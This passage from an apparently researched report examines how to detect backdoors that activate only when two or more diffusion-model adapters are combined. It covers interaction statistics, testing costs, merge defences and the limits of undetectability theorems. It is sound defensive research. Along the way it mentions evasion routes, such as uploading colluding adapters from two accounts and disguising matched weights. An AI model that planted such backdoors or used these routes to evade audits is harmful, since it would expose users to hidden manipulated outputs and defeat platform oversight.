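| Comparison with a clean text encoder | Text encoder | Could expose the encoder if the test includes the trigger, but not the denoiser (inferred) | Finds nothing, as the hidden changes are in the denoiser (inferred) |
| Adapter scan: TokenScanner | One adapter that reacts strongly to a word | Does not cover a full encoder or denoiser. If the encoder change came as an adapter, it could miss the signal (inferred) | Probably misses both adapters (inferred) |
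| Test images from one component with clean partners | The component under test | Probably miss it, even with the right trigger (inferred) | Probably miss it, though 3–5% of images show the target (inferred) |

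## What would a test for combinations have to do, and what would it cost?

A test for combinations would have to run components together and isolate any effect that neither produces alone. The interaction formula in the *LoRango* paper isolates this effect, but nobody seems to have built a detector from it. Harmless adapters interact too, so a defender would first have to learn how much interaction is normal. Under rough assumptions, testing every pair among 10,000 adapters would take one graphics processor (GPU) about 32 years, though a large platform could split the work among many machines. Testing every group of three would take the same GPU about 106,000 years.

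### Subtracting what each part does alone

The test needs four images made from the same prompt and the same starting noise: one with adapters A and B, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither. Let $y$ be a list of numbers that describes an image, such as its CLIP embedding. The interaction statistic is the one used earlier for success rates:

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0$$

The vector $I$ is zero if the two adapters' effects add up, so anything left over comes from the combination. Measuring success rates requires knowing the target, but with a general description of the image, the defender only has to measure the length of $I$.

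For example, the prompt might be "a dog on a beach", with an adapter A that gives images a watercolor style and an adapter B that adds a red scarf. A vision model scores each image from 0 to 1 on three features (the numbers are invented).

| Adapters loaded | Watercolor | Scarf | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A and B, harmless | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
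| A and B, backdoored | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

For the harmless pair, $I = (0, -0.1, 0)$, which has a length of 0.1. For the backdoored pair, $I = (0, -0.1, -0.8)$, which has a length of about 0.81. Comparing "both" with "neither" would work much less well, because each pair makes large changes that the user asked for. That difference has a length of 0.92 for the harmless pair and 1.22 for the backdoored pair.

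An interaction alone is not a sign of malice. *LoRango* relies on layers that multiply internal values, and harmless adapters that change the values in such a layer can also interact.

The statistic extends to larger groups by adding and subtracting the terms for every smaller group. Testing three adapters together takes eight sets of images, and testing $k$ adapters takes $2^k$.

It can also miss a backdoor that needs a word in the prompt as well as two altered parts, as CBACT2I does, because $I$ stays near zero until a test prompt contains that word.

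### A signal that needs the clean versions

LoRango's published figures show that its adapters interact strongly, although the paper gives no values of the statistic for images. Each altered adapter started as a clean one. Subtracting the clean pair's statistic from the altered pair's removes $y_0$ and leaves

$$I^{\text{alt}}-I^{\text{clean}} = (y_{AB}^{\text{alt}}-y_{AB}^{\text{clean}})-(y_A^{\text{alt}}-y_A^{\text{clean}})-(y_B^{\text{alt}}-y_B^{\text{clean}})$$

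The sizes of the brackets are the CLIP distances given earlier, 0.16 to 0.25 for the pair and about 0.01 for each adapter alone. A CLIP distance $d$ corresponds to a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2d}$ between embeddings of length 1. For the target that changes the main object, the straight-line distance is about 0.65 for the pair, and 0.16 and 0.15 for the adapters alone. Even if the two small shifts pointed in the same direction as the large one, they would add up to only 0.31, so at least 0.34 must come from the interaction. For the other three targets, the interaction must contribute at least 0.28 to 0.43.

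These differences are large, but a defender without the clean versions can measure only $I^{\text{alt}}$ and compare it with the same statistic for pairs of other people's adapters. *LoRango* gives no data on such pairs.

### Harmless adapters interact too

The best available numbers come from language models. Ding tested a colluding pair of adapters on Llama 3 8B and also combined each one with an ordinary coding adapter. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered and the interaction calculated from those percentages.

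| Pair | Both loaded | First only | Second only | Neither | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding adapters 1 and 2 | 60.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.6 | +63.6 |
| Coding adapter and colluding adapter 1 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 0.9 | 5.6 | +5.1 |
| Coding adapter and colluding adapter 2 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | −7.7 |

The colluding pair is easy to distinguish here, but the mismatched pairs also have interactions of several points. Two pairs are far too few to set a threshold, and both include an altered adapter. Ding also knew which behaviour to measure.

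Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, give more evidence that the effects of ordinary adapters don't simply add up. They merged four public adapters into Llama 3.1 8B, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 70.7% to 60.3%. With the adapters at half strength, the score was 70.5%, whereas damage proportional to strength would have lowered it to about 65.5%. On a programming test, the half-strength result was closer to proportional.

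Image adapters interfere with one another as well. Lyu and colleagues stacked four style modules on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the CLIP score without the trigger fell from 30.6 to 23.4. This doesn't prove an interaction, because four separate losses could add up to the same fall. The LoRango experiments give more direct evidence. Adding one unrelated adapter increased the backdoor's average shift towards its target by 35% for the pair that disrupts the scene, while adding four reduced it by 31% for the style pair.

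A threshold would also have to be very strict. With about 50 million pairs, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give 50,000 false alarms. Keeping them to 50 would require a rate of one in a million. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a platform would have to test about three million harmless pairs with no false alarms.

A platform that tests every pair can learn what is normal from its own results, because nearly all the pairs are harmless. It can also compare each adapter's interaction with one partner against its interactions with the other 9,998. This would distinguish a style adapter that clashes with every partner from an adapter that reacts to only one. In *LoRango*'s set of four pairs, the average shift towards the target was 0.025 to 0.085 for matched pairs and no more than 0.001 in either direction for mismatched ones. Measuring those shifts requires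 knowing the target, so it is unclear whether a general description of the image would separate the pairs as well.

### Counting the combinations

Ding uses a repository of 10,000 adapters to show how quickly the work grows. Checking adapters one at a time takes 10,000 tests. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

and the number of groups of three is about 167 billion. The number of possible subsets of any size, $2^{10{,}000}$, has 3,011 digits.

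The table assumes 20 images per combination and one second per image. The last two rows also assume that 1,000 authors uploaded ten adapters each.

| What the platform tests | Combinations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Every adapter alone | 10,000 | 2.3 days |
| Every pair | 49,995,000 | 32 years |
| Every group of three | 167 billion | 106,000 years |
| One new adapter with each existing one | 10,000 | 2.3 days |
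| Pairs by the same author | 45,000 | 10 days |
| Groups of three by the same author | 120,000 | 28 days |

The four-part formula adds only a few days to the time needed to test pairs, rather than quadrupling it. Every pair can use the same images for single adapters and the bare model, provided the prompts and noise stay the same.

With 1,000 GPUs, testing every pair would take about 12 days, and testing every group of three would take 106 years. A large platform may therefore be able to test every pair, but not every larger group. Real collections can be bigger than Ding's example. If 69% of the 63,288 image adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues were for FLUX, those alone would form about 950 million pairs, which would take 600 GPU-years to test. FLUX may also need more than one second per image, depending on the version and hardware.

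Testing in two stages would take less compute. Generating two images for each of the 50 million pairs would take about 3.2 GPU-years, and generating 20 more for each of the most suspicious 1% would add 0.3. This should work for a pair like LoRango's, which activates almost every time, but it would miss many pairs that activate only occasionally.

A platform might be able to screen pairs of adapters without generating images. In LoRango, one adapter writes a pattern into the denoiser and the other responds to it, so their weights have to match in some sense. The platform could check all pairs for unusually well-matched weights using little computation. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an attacker who knew about the check might be able to disguise the match.

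### Cheaper strategies and their gaps

The simplest saving is to test only the combinations that people load. Suppose someone loads six adapters, two of which form a backdoor. Testing all 64 subsets with 20 images each would take about 21 minutes at one second per image. A shorter test asks whether each adapter does more in the full set than it does alone:

$$(y_{\text{all}} - y_{\text{all without A}}) - (y_A - y_0)$$

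For six adapters, this takes 14 sets of images and under five minutes. The two altered adapters should get high scores, and the other four should score lower unless they clash with something. The user can then test the two suspects as a pair. But people change the strength of each adapter, and a result at one strength may not hold at another. The user also needs a threshold, which a platform can supply more easily.

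A platform could instead prioritise combinations of adapters that share an author or that somebody recommends using together, since an attacker has to get people to combine them. Ding's results suggest that attackers have little reason to use large groups. A colluding group of three raised the share of harmful requests answered from 60.5% to 65.4%, but a fourth adapter added nothing. Every extra adapter also makes people less likely to load the full group. Testing same-author pairs and groups of three would take only about 38 GPU-days in the example above. An attacker can easily evade this by using two accounts and recommending the combination in a forum post. Records of which adapters people load together would cover some of those cases.

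Replacing any one altered component with a trusted version should disable a combination-only backdoor, even if nobody has detected it. This is practical for a standard text encoder but much harder for an adapter downloaded to draw one particular character, because there may be no trusted adapter that does the same thing.

Provenance records are useful for showing where a component came from, but they provide little evidence of whether it is safe. Aharon and colleagues propose two basic checks for language-model adapters. The declared base model must match the one in use, and the weight changes must be large enough to have an effect. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. One adapter trained for the wrong version of Llama more than doubled the loss on the mathematics test, from 9.2 to 21.7 points, so removing such files first should reduce false alarms in a combination test.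 However, Aharon and colleagues state that a backdoored adapter can pass these checks.

*LoRA-Key* (2026) describes a watermark for image adapters that has to remain detectable after someone combines them with others. The watermark could help trace the author of a harmful adapter, but it wouldn't reveal the harm, and an attacker could watermark an adapter as easily as anyone else.

### Audits that look at combinations

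Several papers from 2025 and 2026 call for checks on combinations, but most of their experiments are on language models or classifiers. Wang and colleagues, who built MergeBackdoor, ran existing detectors on models before and after merging. The detectors largely failed on the separate models, so the researchers call for audits throughout the merging process.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends detection both before and after merging. It also reports that fine-tuning a dormant model before the merge can activate its backdoor. A test for a single component could therefore be to train it a little further and check for unwanted behaviour. The paper treats the activation as a failure of a defence and doesn't develop it into a detector.

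For diffusion models, the closest published work seems to be *DiffSafeMerge*, a method that tries to keep backdoors out of merged models. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, start with several versions of one model and a trusted original. For each version, they remove its contribution to one block of the denoiser at a time. They then compare the effect of the removal on ordinary noise with its effect on slightly disturbed noise:

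$$(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})_{\text{disturbed}}-(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise prediction. This has the same form as the interaction statistic, except that a disturbance to the input replaces the second component. If the effect is large and keeps a similar direction when the merging proportions change, the method moves that block back towards the trusted original.

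The test needs about $K N_B T (F+1)(1+MG)$ denoiser runs, for $K$ sets of merging proportions, $N_B$ batches of images, $T$ time steps, $F$ kinds of disturbance, $M$ versions and $G$ blocks. Zhang and colleagues used two versions, three sets of proportions, three steps and four disturbances. With ten blocks and one batch, that would be 945 runs, about as many as generating 19 images in 50 steps each. Checking one merge therefore takes little compute, but a platform would still have to choose which merges to check.

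The experiments covered 14 merges of models that generate images from noise without a prompt. Ordinary averaging left a backdoor active in four of them, with success rates of 48% to 100% in three and 0.2% in the fourth. After *DiffSafeMerge*, no triggered image matched its target. It's less clear that the scoring was responsible, because in one case that the researchers examined closely, weakening every contribution equally also removed the backdoor, with slightly better image quality.

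*DiffSafeMerge* also does not show how to detect combination-only backdoors. Its method reduces a backdoor's effect without detecting whether one is present, and every harmful model in the tests had a working backdoor of its own.

*LoRAtorio* (2025) screens image adapters for quality, not backdoors, before combining them. It measures how much each adapter changes the base model's noise prediction. In a single pass, this measurement separated two deliberately corrupted adapters from five good ones. LoRango's adapters behave almost like their clean versions when loaded alone, so they would probably pass this kind of check.

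### What the undetectability theorems cover

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but the proofs cover much simpler models than Stable Diffusion. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the first such results, for classifiers, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their definition, a backdoor lets someone with a secret key change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. It is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

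Their first theorem concerns a defender who can only run the classifier. Like most cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

The second set of results concerns a defender who can examine all the weights and the training data. These results cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, one based on cosines and the other on ReLU units. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems are hard for the cosine network, and that finding a sparse hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard for the ReLU network.

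The first idea, a signature check, would probably carry over to image generators, since it could be placed in front of any program that accepts a long enough input, such as a prompt or an array of starting noise. But the theorem is about classifiers, and the construction doesn't hide the check from someone who reads the weights. The results on visible weights don't extend to a U-Net or a transformer with many trained layers.

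These theorems don't make LoRango undetectable. They assume the defender never finds the secret input, whereas an active LoRango pair changes images for ordinary prompts. Each adapter's partner works a little like a key, but the attacker has to publish it so that people will load it. A platform with 10,000 adapters therefore has at most 9,999 candidates to try for each one, far fewer than the possible keys of a digital signature. A combination that also required a signed prompt would be much harder to find.

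Later papers have extended the theory without reaching diffusion models:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers more kinds of network, even when the defender sees the weights. It depends on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow in practice, and the honest models have to contain scrambled programs too.
- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that efficient algorithms can't distinguish certain backdoored classifiers from a specially constructed set of clean ones. Those clean models need not resemble anything that normal training produces, so a defender might still notice that the weights are unusual.
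- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks and defenders with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be random, fixed and compressing, the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The backdoor makes very different inputs give nearly the same output, which is not how the attacks on image generators work.

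Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result that favours the defender. It applies to backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is impossible to reconstruct. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and the theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who write a secret directly into the weights.

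### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the defender chooses a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two answers, which cancels $u$. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted one particular sum gains almost nothing, because the defender rarely uses the program to compute that sum.

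Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few dominant Fourier components. They assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. The 2022 paper has a simpler method that adds random noise to the input and averages the outputs, but it works only if there is a limit on how much the trigger changes the input.

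Image generation doesn't have the structure that these proofs need. A prompt has many acceptable images, and no known method can recover a correct picture of a boat from the pictures for several random prompts. Averaging those pictures would produce a blur.
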